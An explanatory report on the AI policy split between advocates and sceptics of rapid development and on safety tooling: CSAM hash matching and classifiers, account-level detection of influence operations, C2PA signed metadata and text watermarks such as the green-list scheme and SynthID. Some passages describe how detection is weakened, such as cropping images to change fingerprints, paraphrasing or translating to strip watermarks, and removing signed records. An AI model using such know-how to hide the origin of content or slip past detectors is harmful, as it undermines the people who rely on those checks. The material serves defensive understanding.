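# AI safety measures that opposing policy camps support, and whether safety tools should be released openly

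## The policy camps, the tools and the meanings of "open"

Safety tooling is the software, models, data and written policies that people use to detect, prevent, trace or measure harm from AI systems or online content. A photo-sharing site uses it to compare uploads with fingerprints of known abuse images, and a chatbot company uses it to screen requests before they reach the model. Such tools have supporters on both sides of the main dispute in AI policy, which is about speed. Advocates of rapid development want companies to build and deploy AI quickly, with few rules on how they develop it. Sceptics of rapid development want governments or companies to slow AI, test it before release or limit its use. A person's view on speed does not settle whether they think the tools should be public, so that anyone can download, inspect and change them.

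### Advocates and sceptics of rapid development

The advocates work in American elections mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns). It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, and Fortune (2025) named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as its backers. The network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Lawyers call this override preemption.

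Part of the case for speed is that delay would do harm. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, has written that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because he expects AI to save people who would die under a slower timetable. Sexton, in *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, describes Andreessen as the most prominent effective accelerationist, a label for people who see faster technological progress as the surest way to improve human life. Advocates also argue that if the United States held back, China would overtake it. Some distrust the motives of the companies that ask for rules. Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis* that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, says laboratories that think the field is moving too fast can slow themselves down without using Washington to hold back their competitors.

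The sceptics have less in common with one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth, and wants to shut down the data centres that train AI, with no exception for governments or armies. Public First, a rival super PAC network with large donations from the AI company Anthropic, also worries about catastrophe but asks only for binding safeguards on the leading developers. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, describe a dispute among people with these fears over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to keep the most responsible developers in the lead. The second plan could require those developers to move quickly.

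Other sceptics object to what AI is already doing. The AI Now Institute, a research group, complains in *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* that AI expands the power of "bosses, landlords, and corporations" at the expense of workers and tenants. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, call people with such concerns "ethicists" and people who fear catastrophe "doomers", and they think the feud between the two groups helps industry lobbyists. The feud became public in March 2023, when a letter from the Future of Life Institute called on laboratories to pause training their most advanced systems for at least six months. Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers working on the social risks of AI. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount that these critics thought the letter gave too much attention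 to speculative dangers and disregarded harms that the industry was already causing.

Arnold and Toner believed that the two groups could still unite around better measurement of AI systems, independent audits, a public record of incidents and clear liability for damage. Several of these are legal duties, which advocates of rapid development resist. A measure that unites the sceptics may therefore not win any support from the other camp.

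The division into two camps is a simplification. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts six factions in American AI politics and notes that a common campaign-finance label, "pro-safety", covers both the Anthropic-backed network and populists who think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. Companies are also hard to sort into camps. Basu reports that by September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google were all calling for a slower race, while OpenAI's president was among the largest donors to Leading the Future.

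Neither camp matches a political party. Each super PAC network runs one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Trump has favoured building faster and regulating less, but Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, is investigating AI's "existential risk", and Mike Rogers, a Trump ally who ran for the Senate in Michigan, said "we must slow down development". The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the Trump ally Steve Bannon have both called for more oversight (Hale, 2026, *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite*). At a conservative forum in Dallas, the investor Joe Lonsdale debated the populist Joe Allen, who described data centres as incubators for "algorithmic immigrants". Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, took the debate as a sign that AI is dividing the right.

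Democrats are also divided. In June 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' own commission on AI refused to support the draft on the day it came out. It also reports that the Republican majority leader, Steve Scalise, who favours preemption, said he would look to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and its chairman, Brett Guthrie, for AI legislation, not to Obernolte. Sanders and the Democratic representative Greg Casar want to go much further, with a ban on superintelligence and prison terms of up to 20 years.

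Groups that campaign for open-source software or civil liberties side with different camps on different issues. In July 2026 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, signed a letter with Andreessen Horowitz, Palantir and Microsoft that urged Washington not to over-restrict open-source software. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), acknowledges not always agreeing with the other signatories. In November 2025 Mozilla had joined more than 250 organisations in asking Congress not to ban state AI laws (Demand Progress, *250+ Orgs to Congress*), and Mozilla Foundation's *Sign the Petition* calls for both openness and "enforceable regulations". Mozilla therefore agrees with Andreessen Horowitz on open models but opposes Leading the Future on state law.

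The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, also decides bill by bill. In 2025 it opposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation and said that it "supports some bills to regulate AI and opposes others". A year later, EFF (2026) wrote to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee with concerns about four other bills, including the Kids Online Safety Act and the CHATBOT Act.

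### Tools and duties

A company can install safety tools voluntarily, whereas safety regulation legally requires it to act, for example by testing a model before release, reporting certain content or paying for damage. People can support a tool and oppose a law about the same harm, and much of the agreement between the camps depends on this.

For example, almost everyone wants online services to keep out child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which includes AI-generated material. Yet ACLU (2025), a joint letter with the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, urged senators to oppose the STOP CSAM Act, arguing that it would undermine encryption. End-to-end encryption hides messages even from the company that carries them, so a company that could be liable for their contents has a reason to weaken or drop the encryption. Someone who accepts that objection can still want a site that stores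 unencrypted pictures to scan them for CSAM.

Safety tools and legal duties affect each other. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the proceedings of a 2024 meeting on AI openness held by Mozilla and Columbia University, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) treat regulation and lower barriers to using the tools as two ways to spread safe practice. They note that developers often find tools that duplicate one another and do not work together, which adds time and cost. They also observe that where rules are missing or unsettled, a company's main motive for installing safeguards is often its reputation. Reputation is a weak motive for a small, little-known firm or one whose customers want the harmful product. A free tool makes safeguards cheaper but does not give an unwilling company a reason to install them. Laws can also create a need for tools. A large site needs software to comply with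 a law against hosting illegal images because it cannot do the work by hand.

Most measures that both camps support fall under three headings. Abuse detection finds illegal or harmful content, accounts or behaviour so that a company can block, review or report it. Content provenance gives information about where content came from and whether AI made or changed it. A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt, an output or a post as allowed or not allowed under a policy. The headings overlap somewhat, since a company may use a classifier to detect abuse.

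### What can be open in a tool

A tool has several parts, and its owner can publish some and keep others private, but people speak of an "open" tool as if openness were a single property.

The source code is the program as its developers wrote it, and it lets outsiders check how the tool works and alter it. If the tool contains a trained model, it also has weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. The training data are the examples from which the model originally learned. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) stress in *Open-Access AI* that these data matter, because outsiders who have only the weights can adjust a model but cannot rebuild it on a different design, and can often only guess where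 a flaw came from. Some safety tools are trained on CSAM, which is a crime to possess, so their training data could never be public.

Written policies are the rules that determine what counts as a violation, for example whether a news photograph of a wounded child may stay up. Two companies can run the same classifier under different policies and remove different things. Test results show how often the tool errs, and on what kind of material. Developers often publish them in a model card, a document that describes a model's purpose, how they tested it and where it performs badly. Some tools also depend on secret keys. A watermark, for example, is a statistical or visual signal that a generator places in content and a detector can later find. In many designs the generator and the detector share a key, and anyone who obtains it may be able to forge or remove the signal. The owner of such a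 system can publish all the code and still keep the key secret.

Whether a tool is open depends on its licence as well as on which files are released. Under the usual definition of open-source software, anyone may run, study, change and redistribute it for any purpose. Meta's Llama 3.2, a language model, had open weights, meaning the public could download and run it. But its licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and listed forbidden uses, and Meta did not release the training data. Nobel and colleagues therefore say it should not be called "open source". Under gated access, at the closed end of the range, an owner offers a tool only to approved users, usually through an online service that keeps the internals private.

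The debate over open safety tools is easy to confuse with the more prominent one over open general-purpose models, which write text or code for almost any purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". As Krikorian summarises the objection, once a model's weights are public, nobody can monitor abuse or revoke access. Nobel and colleagues add that a determined person can remove such a model's safeguards for less than $200. A classifier that only returns the label "allowed" or "not allowed" cannot write malware. The main worry about publishing it is that people may study it to learn what it misses.

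In practice developers mix open and closed models and tools. François and colleagues mention a closed moderation service from the French company Mistral that can screen the traffic of open models. They also mention PAPILLON, an open tool that rewrites a user's query to a closed model on the user's own machine, so that private details do not go to the company that runs the model. A person could consistently want the most capable general-purpose models closed and the filters around them open. But the model and the filter are harder to separate when developers make a safety classifier by retraining a general-purpose language model, since the published weights then contain some of the original model's abilities.

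### How to measure a detector

Claims about safety tools usually come as percentages, and three of these measures are easy to mix up. Recall is the share of harmful items that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 uploads, 100 of them harmful, and runs a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. The detector flags 90 of the harmful uploads and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones.

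| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 1,090 | about 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 90 divided by 1,090, or about 8%. A moderator who opens the flagged items will find roughly eleven innocent uploads for each harmful one, even though the detector passes 99.9% of innocent uploads correctly. The reason is the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful, which in this case is one in ten thousand. In general:

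precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Better recall hardly improves precision. A detector that caught all 100 harmful uploads, with the same false positive rate, would still have a precision of only 9%. Cutting the original detector's false positive rate to 0.01% would raise its precision to about 47%. If 10,000 of the million uploads were harmful, the original detector would reach 90% precision. Precision on a test set in which half the items are harmful is therefore a poor predictor of precision on a site where almost none are.

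How much low precision matters depends on what the site does with a flag. Staff can review 1,090 flagged items, but if the site closes accounts automatically, the detector shuts out about 1,000 people who did nothing wrong.

Many detectors score each item, and the operator picks the threshold above which an item is flagged. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. Outsiders who can see the scores can calculate recall and precision at every threshold. François and colleagues point out that some closed services do not return these scores, so developers who use them cannot calculate the standard measures of this trade-off.

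## How abuse detection works

Companies that look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) usually compare each uploaded image with a list of known abuse images. If nothing matches, a classifier estimates whether the image shows abuse. A person then reviews the flagged images, and the company reports confirmed material to the authorities. Some misuse, such as a propaganda campaign that uses a dozen accounts, can't be detected from a single image or message, so companies also study how accounts behave over time.

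### From upload to report

Suppose someone uploads a photograph to a file-sharing site. The site first computes a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. An ordinary file hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. One simple kind of perceptual hashing, called difference hashing, shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, and records whether each square is brighter than the one to its right. Each row gives eight yes-or-no answers, and the 64 answers from the whole grid form the hash.

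To compare two pictures, the software counts how many of the 64 answers differ. A resized copy might differ from the original in two or three answers, and an unrelated picture in about 32. The operator decides how many differences still count as a match. A higher limit catches more edited copies but also matches more innocent pictures by chance. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft system that many sites use against CSAM, computes a more elaborate fingerprint on the same principle.

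The site also needs a hash list, which holds the fingerprints of images that people have confirmed as CSAM, but not the images themselves. The main American supplier is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that runs the CyberTipline, a national reporting channel. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance*, a page for software developers, warns that some suppliers offer only the matching technology or only the list. It points small firms to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline with a matching service that needs little technical skill, and to the Tech Coalition, an industry group that sublicenses PhotoDNA to eligible companies.

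A match is strong evidence because someone has already examined the original image. But matching finds only images on the list, so it misses new photographs, and it can miss an old one that someone has cropped or mirrored enough to change the fingerprint.

Image generators make this gap much larger, because anyone with one can produce new pictures that are on no list. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* estimates from a sample that Grok, Elon Musk's AI tool, generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, 23,000 of them of children. Not all of those 23,000 would meet a legal definition of CSAM, but at about 2,000 a day, reviewers would struggle to confirm and list them before more appeared. Sites can still use matching to recognise some generated images when they circulate again, because NCMEC keeps a list of confirmed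 AI-generated CSAM.

The photograph goes to a classifier only if hash matching, which always runs first, finds no match. Hive's *CSAM Detection* documents this order for a commercial service that Hive built with Thorn, a nonprofit that develops child-safety technology. The classifier divides its confidence among three classes: CSAM, pornography without children, and everything else. A picture might score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. To tell the first class from the second, the classifier has to judge age from appearance, which is unreliable for older teenagers and young-looking adults.

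Some other suppliers sell proxy systems, which infer abuse from indirect signals such as a person's estimated age. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, proxy systems miss CSAM that does not fit their signals, and a safety engineer usually cannot find out which approach a supplier has taken. Google's classifier ranks files by how urgently a person should look at them.

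A human reviewer then decides whether the flagged image is CSAM. Reviewers can see context that the software cannot, but they may disagree about borderline images. WeProtect's *A vital new resource in the fight against child sexual abuse material* describes free guidelines from Google that are meant to make these decisions more consistent. Viewing these images can damage reviewers' mental health. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) lists protection from this exposure as one benefit of classifiers, which spare people from opening every file.

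When a reviewer confirms the image, the company sends a report to NCMEC or its local equivalent and may also close the account. OpenAI advises developers to include as much information as they can, such as the user's IP address and device identifiers, so that the report reaches the right police force and helps to identify the suspect. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says that the company reports every instance, including uploads of CSAM and requests for it, and bans the account immediately. Its child-safety team sends NCMEC a further report if the abuse seems to be continuing.

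ROOST, a nonprofit that develops free safety software, explains in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that a small group of companies sends most of the reports, while thousands of registered providers send too few or none. The totals therefore measure how much companies detect and report, and they could rise without any rise in abuse. That caution applies to the Internet Watch Foundation's count of more than 8,000 reports of AI-generated material in the first half of 2025, 14% more than a year earlier (BusinessGhana, *OpenAI releases a new safety blueprint*).

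AI companies also use these tools to check training data and user uploads. OpenAI and the video-generation company Runway both search their training data for CSAM and remove it. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes doing this with a combination of hash matching and classifiers. OpenAI has also caught users who upload CSAM and ask ChatGPT to describe it in detail. Checking the upload lets the company block the request before the model answers.

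### OpenAI's CSAM image classifier

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for images that match no hash list, along with a model card that ROOST describes as the first for any CSAM classifier. Suppliers had previously published very little about how accurate their classifiers were, so the release allows a closer look at how well this step works.

Since possessing CSAM is a crime, OpenAI could not simply collect its own training examples. NCMEC helped OpenAI design, train and evaluate the classifier, and Rodriguez and colleagues say the partnership gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases. The card also covers the removal of duplicate images (OpenAI, 2026), which matters because an image in both the training and test data makes a classifier look better than it is.

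The classifier scores each image for the likelihood that it shows abuse. A separate signal indicates whether the image may be AI-generated, a feature OpenAI says no other widely available classifier offers. Investigators want to know this because a photograph may show a child they could still rescue. *OpenAI wants to stop deepfakes from overwhelming child abuse tiplines* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that police and nonprofits are finding it harder to keep up with the volume of material. The signal can help them choose which images to open first. It would be a poor reason to discard an image, because a mistake could leave a real child without help, and an AI-edited picture may also show a real child.

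OpenAI tested the classifier offline, on a fixed set of labelled images kept out of training, and online, on images from real users. The offline test covered both photographs and AI-generated pictures and broke down the results by age, race and sex. The classifier flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported racial groups.

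Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that if the test images resemble real cases, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. They want OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement. They also point out that the tags follow American racial categories, which do not measure physical appearance. They add that a classifier trained on different data, such as Britain's Child Abuse Image Database, would probably perform differently. No other supplier has published comparable figures, so nobody outside those companies knows whether rival products do better. A site could catch more of the missed images by lowering the threshold, but it would also wrongly flag more images.

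The online evaluation compared the classifier with OpenAI's existing tool. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images and find roughly the same number of abusive ones. It also reports that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse, which is the same improvement expressed another way. If the existing tool flagged 10,000 images and 1,000 were abusive, the new one would flag 5,200, of which about 1,000 would be abusive. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, would rise from 10% to about 19%.

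The 10% in that example is invented, but the comparison would be the same if the old tool's precision had been 1% or 40%. The 48% cut in reviews saves reviewers a lot of time, and staff see fewer innocent users' pictures. The figure doesn't measure how many abusive images both tools missed. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) reports that the images came from ChatGPT, so the saving may be different on a dating site or a photo archive.

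Three outside companies tried the classifier before release, and each reported a different kind of result:

| Company | Reported result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal, which hosts image and video generators | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision among the highest-scoring images only |
| invideo AI, which makes video-generation software | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often the company acted on a flag |
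| SafetyKit, a moderation company | The classifier detected 90% of cases with drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall on one type of material |

The 72% and the 90% are therefore not comparable. Fal's result is encouraging for a company that has few reviewers and looks only at the top scores, but it does not measure how much CSAM scored lower and went unseen.

According to the card, the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. The company also warns that precision on the offline test set can differ greatly from precision on a live service, where the base rate is usually much lower.

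Outsiders would struggle to check any of these numbers because US law prohibits testing an AI model with CSAM, even simulated CSAM. OpenAI complained about this in 2025 and asked for legal protection for such testing. The card calls for shared, independent benchmarks of CSAM detectors. Rebecca Portnoff, ROOST's first scientific fellow, is leading its new research on how accurate existing tools are.

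The classifier is not public, but OpenAI offers it free to organisations that apply and are approved. Applicants need a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's free review program, Coop, provides both and connects to the classifier. Even with these free tools, a small site still has to find people to review the images. OpenAI forbids users from submitting images they already know are CSAM, and tells them not to send suspected CSAM to its general moderation model, which anyone with an OpenAI developer account can use.

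### Misuse that shows only across accounts

Image scanning does not help against a fraudster who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar of an email, and the request itself looks ordinary. If forty accounts submit such emails in one week, all telling the same story about a blocked inheritance under different names, it looks like a scam. Hacking can be just as hard to spot from one message, since security staff and intruders ask many of the same questions about how a login page works. A series of questions about one company's network, followed by a request for code to steal its passwords, is stronger evidence of hacking.

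Investigators therefore look for connections between accounts and for changes in what an account does. OpenAI's guidance mentions usernames, email addresses and device identifiers as ways to recognise people who return after a ban. Tracing misuse is harder when people reach a model through another company's app, because all the requests arrive from the app's account. OpenAI asks developers to include a "safety identifier", a code unique to each end user, with every request. This lets the company trace misuse to one person without cutting off everyone else on the app. OpenAI recommends creating the code by hashing the person's username or email address, so that it does not reveal who they are.

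Investigating a small clue can uncover a larger operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how investigating AI-generated social media posts led the company to a supposed expert institute in Israel. The institute's website contained copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia.

A case that OpenAI made public on 8 October 2026 shows how different abuse detection is from filtering content. The company had banned two groups of accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian group ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators recruited people in Latin America who apparently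 did honest research and did not know they were working for Russians. The operation's main purpose was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, though some of the activity targeted politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unidentified superior about what they had done, rather than to write propaganda. A filter for harmful text would be unlikely to stop an office report in Russian, but these reports let OpenAI see the whole operation. The operators also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. At least some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials, which are better evidence of impact than the operators' reports, since the operators had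 an obvious reason to exaggerate.

The Iranian group invented seven journalists and offered articles under their names to online publications, covering the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The group also used ChatGPT to write social media comments, which attracted little attention. The earliest article OpenAI identified dates from July 2025, fifteen months before the announcement.

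Both groups hid their location with VPNs, services that route a connection through another country. A ban closes their accounts but leaves their websites, contacts and published articles in place. They can also open new accounts or move to an open-weight model on their own computers, where no company monitors them. Companies therefore try to share what they learn. OpenAI says it gave information on both groups to the authorities, and its report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* is the latest in a series that goes back two and a half years. Other companies and journalists can use such reports to look for the same people elsewhere. But OpenAI decides how much to disclose, and it did not name the outlets that ran the Iranian articles, so their readers have no easy way to learn that the authors did not exist.

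Companies share information about child exploitation more directly, through a Tech Coalition programme called Lantern that lets them exchange signals about abuse across platforms. OpenAI joined in November 2026. The programme exists because an offender may meet a child on a gaming site, move the conversation to a messaging app and store pictures with a third company, so each company sees only its own part. If the gaming site bans the offender and shares an email address, for example, the others can check whether they have an account with that address and investigate it.

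Detection can lead to penalties short of a ban. When someone tries to find abusive material through ChatGPT, OpenAI now shows a warning, removes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours, but keeps information about specialist help available. Repeated attempts can lead to longer suspensions, account closure or a report to the authorities. The milder first response makes some sense for people who have searched but not uploaded anything, and it does less damage when the software is wrong.

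### Wrongful flags and private surveillance

When a parent photographs a child's rash for a doctor, a classifier may be unable to tell the picture from an abusive one. If the company acts on the classifier's score alone, the parent could lose an email account and years of photographs, and might have to answer questions from the police. Because so few uploads are abusive, most of the images the classifier flags may be innocent.

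Suppliers reply that a score should only prompt a closer look. OpenAI recommends human review and provides its classifier only to companies that have a way to carry out that review. Review seems to change outcomes. At invideo AI, three in four flagged cases did not lead to a ban, although some may have been real violations that the company handled in another way. Coop also includes an appeals process. These protections depend on reviewers having enough time and training, and on the company being willing to admit a mistake. Sharing signals adds another risk, because one company's error can put an innocent person under suspicion at several others. The receiving company can limit that risk by looking for its own evidence before it acts on a signal.

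The privacy objection would remain even if the software made no mistakes. A private company searches every user without a warrant, and almost all of those users are innocent. Matching software also works with any list of hashes. A government that wanted to find copies of a protest leaflet could ask a company to add the leaflet's hash, and outsiders could not easily discover this, because they cannot lawfully inspect the images behind a CSAM list.

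OpenAI answers part of this objection by saying that its experts review content only after a classifier has flagged it, and that only trained staff on the responsible teams can see it. Hive converts each file into a list of numbers, permanently deletes the original and runs its classifier on the numbers. Such measures limit who sees a picture and how long a company keeps it. They will not satisfy someone who objects to the automatic search itself, or who fears that a later government will change the list. End-to-end encryption protects such people better, and the ACLU opposed the STOP CSAM Act because it wanted to preserve that encryption.

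Account-level investigation is more intrusive than hash matching because staff have to read what people wrote and judge what they meant. OpenAI learned about the Russian operation from documents that the people running it considered private. In political cases, a company could also come to treat an unpopular opinion as evidence of manipulation. OpenAI defines covert influence operations as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion" in which the people responsible hide who they are or what they want. That definition allows users to praise Russia under their own names. But only OpenAI can see the full evidence in each case, so the public has to trust that it applies the definition equally to operations that favour the United States.

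## How content provenance works

Content provenance deals only with where content came from, while abuse detection judges whether it is harmful. A developer can attach a signed record to a file or hide a watermark in the content while generating it. If the developer did neither, anyone who wants to know the origin has to judge from the content alone.

### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry body that publishes it. AI companies, camera makers and photo-editing programs all use it. Records of this kind are known publicly as Content Credentials.

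When someone asks an image generator for a picture of a flooded street, the generator also writes a few statements about the picture, such as the name of the tool and that AI made it. It computes an ordinary file hash of the picture, not a perceptual one. It then combines the hashes of the statements and the picture into a single claim, and signs the claim with a private key, a number that only the generator's company holds. In C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials*, the whole package is a "manifest", which the generator stores inside the image file.

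Software that supports the standard can later check the file. It recomputes the hash to see whether anyone has changed the picture since the signing. It uses the company's public key, which anyone may have, to confirm that the signature came from the matching private key. Then it looks for the signer on a trust list, because a fraudster can also create a key and sign a false statement. C2PA (2025) has one trust list for signers and another for the services that time-stamp signatures. With a trusted time-stamp, software can still confirm years later that the signer's credentials were valid on the day of signing.

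A valid credential proves that a particular company or device signed this record for this exact file. It doesn't prove that the record is true, so the viewer still has to decide whether to believe the signer. It also doesn't prove that the scene was real, since a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a staged event. A credential from an AI company may not mean that its AI created the content. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that people often use Claude to convert or translate other people's work, and that the resulting file can carry Claude's mark.

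The method's weakness is that the record travels beside the content and is easy to lose. OpenAI says ordinary events such as uploads, downloads, resizing, screenshots and changes of file format can remove or break it. If a social network strips the manifest from the picture of the flooded street, a viewer can't tell the picture from one that never had a manifest. The standard offers a partial remedy called "soft bindings", which the technical website ImgKey describes as perceptual hashes or watermarks that can link a stripped copy back to its record. They work only if someone has kept the record and the site looks it up.

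### The green-list watermark

A watermark is part of the content, so it remains when the metadata is removed. Text is the hardest content to watermark because it has no pixels to adjust, only a choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposed making the model favor words from a pseudorandom "green list". Companies have since adopted other designs, but the green list is still the easiest way to understand how a text watermark works and why it sometimes fails.

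A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. The watermarking software feeds the last few tokens and a secret key into a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software then adds a small bonus, δ, to the scores of the green tokens. The split changes at each position because the preceding tokens change, so no word is green throughout the text.

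With δ = 2, the bonus multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If a green word and a red word were equally likely, the model now picks the green one about 88% of the time. If a red word had a 99% probability, because it is the correct surname or the only code that will run, the model still picks it about 93% of the time. The watermark therefore builds up where several words would fit and hardly appears in facts, quotations and code.

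The detector needs the key but not the model, as *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) explains. It rebuilds the green list at every position, counts how many tokens are green and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A text written without the watermark should contain about γT green tokens by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from γT. So z is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds γT.

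In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, 100 green tokens are expected by chance. If 130 are green, the excess is 30. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1, so z is 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. Between one and two in every 100,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

The watermark is harder to detect in short texts. A passage of 40 tokens with the same 65% share of green tokens has a z of only 1.9, and three or four in every hundred unmarked passages would score at least that high. Mixing in human writing also lowers z. If a person wrote half of the 200 tokens and the model wrote the rest, the expected green count falls to 115 and z to about 2.1. A developer can make the mark stronger in a short text by using a smaller green list and a larger bonus, but this excludes more of the words the model would otherwise have chosen. Kirchenbauer and colleagues got an average z above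 5 from as few as 35 tokens with δ = 2 by using beam search, which compares several continuations before choosing one.

This arithmetic lets whoever runs the detector set the false positive rate in advance by choosing the z at which it reports a watermark. The estimate is good as long as the text doesn't repeat itself much. The share of marked texts that the detector misses is less predictable, because it depends on how much freedom the model had in choosing each text's words, as *BiMark* (2025) points out.

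### SynthID

More companies have publicly adopted Google DeepMind's SynthID than any other watermark. PPC Land, a marketing news site, dates the first version to August 2023, when it covered only images from one Google service. Google extended it to text and video in 2024. For audio, SynthID puts the signal in the sound wave. It marks each frame of a video and handles the soundtrack separately, so a check may find a mark in ten seconds of speech but none in the pictures.

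In the text version, the model draws several candidate tokens using its normal probabilities. The key and the preceding tokens determine a random-looking score for each candidate, and the candidates go through a knockout tournament in which the higher score advances. The winner becomes the next token. Text written this way has higher scores than chance would produce, and a detector with the key can measure the excess. The tournament chooses only among tokens the model has already drawn, whereas a green list can promote a word the model would rarely use. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), which describes the company's own version of SynthID, makes this point in response to the fear that Claude will start using odd synonyms.

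The evidence mostly suggests that watermarking doesn't make a model's answers worse. Google DeepMind added the watermark to some of the live responses from its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference either. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) cites other research in which watermarks made models worse at following instructions or at particular tasks. Ratings from ordinary users might not pick up a small loss of that kind, and its size depends on the watermark's type and strength.

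SynthID spread quickly in 2025 and 2026. Google had used it to mark more than 10 billion items by May 2025, when the company launched a detection portal. The count had passed 20 billion by the time Google announced in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that anyone could upload a picture and ask whether Google's AI had made it. InfoQ (2026) reported in May that OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao and ElevenLabs were adopting the system, and Massin (2026) also listed Apple as a partner in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. OpenAI puts both a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark on its images because the record holds more detail and the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

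Claude models released since 2 August 2026 have watermarked their text from launch, and Anthropic has added the watermark to many older ones. For several of those older models, the watermark may be unreliable when a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words. Each company holds its own key, so a detector for Claude's text can't recognise text from another company's model, even if that model also uses SynthID.

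Anthropic expects its text watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, and says that translation or heavy paraphrase by someone else can also remove it. Image watermarks generally survive more ordinary handling, though not everything. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, reports that internet users have built tools they say can remove SynthID marks. Watermarks are therefore good at identifying AI content that people share without trying to hide its origin, but less dependable when someone is trying to hide it.

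### Content without a mark

A missing mark is not evidence that a person made something. The content may come from a model that predates marking, the passage may be too short, or a website may have stripped the record. The content may also come from an open-weight model. Developers can add Google's published text-watermarking code to such models, but a person who runs the model on a home computer can leave it out. Signed records have a related problem, because a signing key doesn't stay secret on a machine that someone else controls. The EU's code of practice on marking therefore makes an exception for software that runs locally and can't keep its key safe. Some researchers have trained the watermark into the model's weights so that it doesn't depend on separate software, though a user who can retrain the weights may weaken it.

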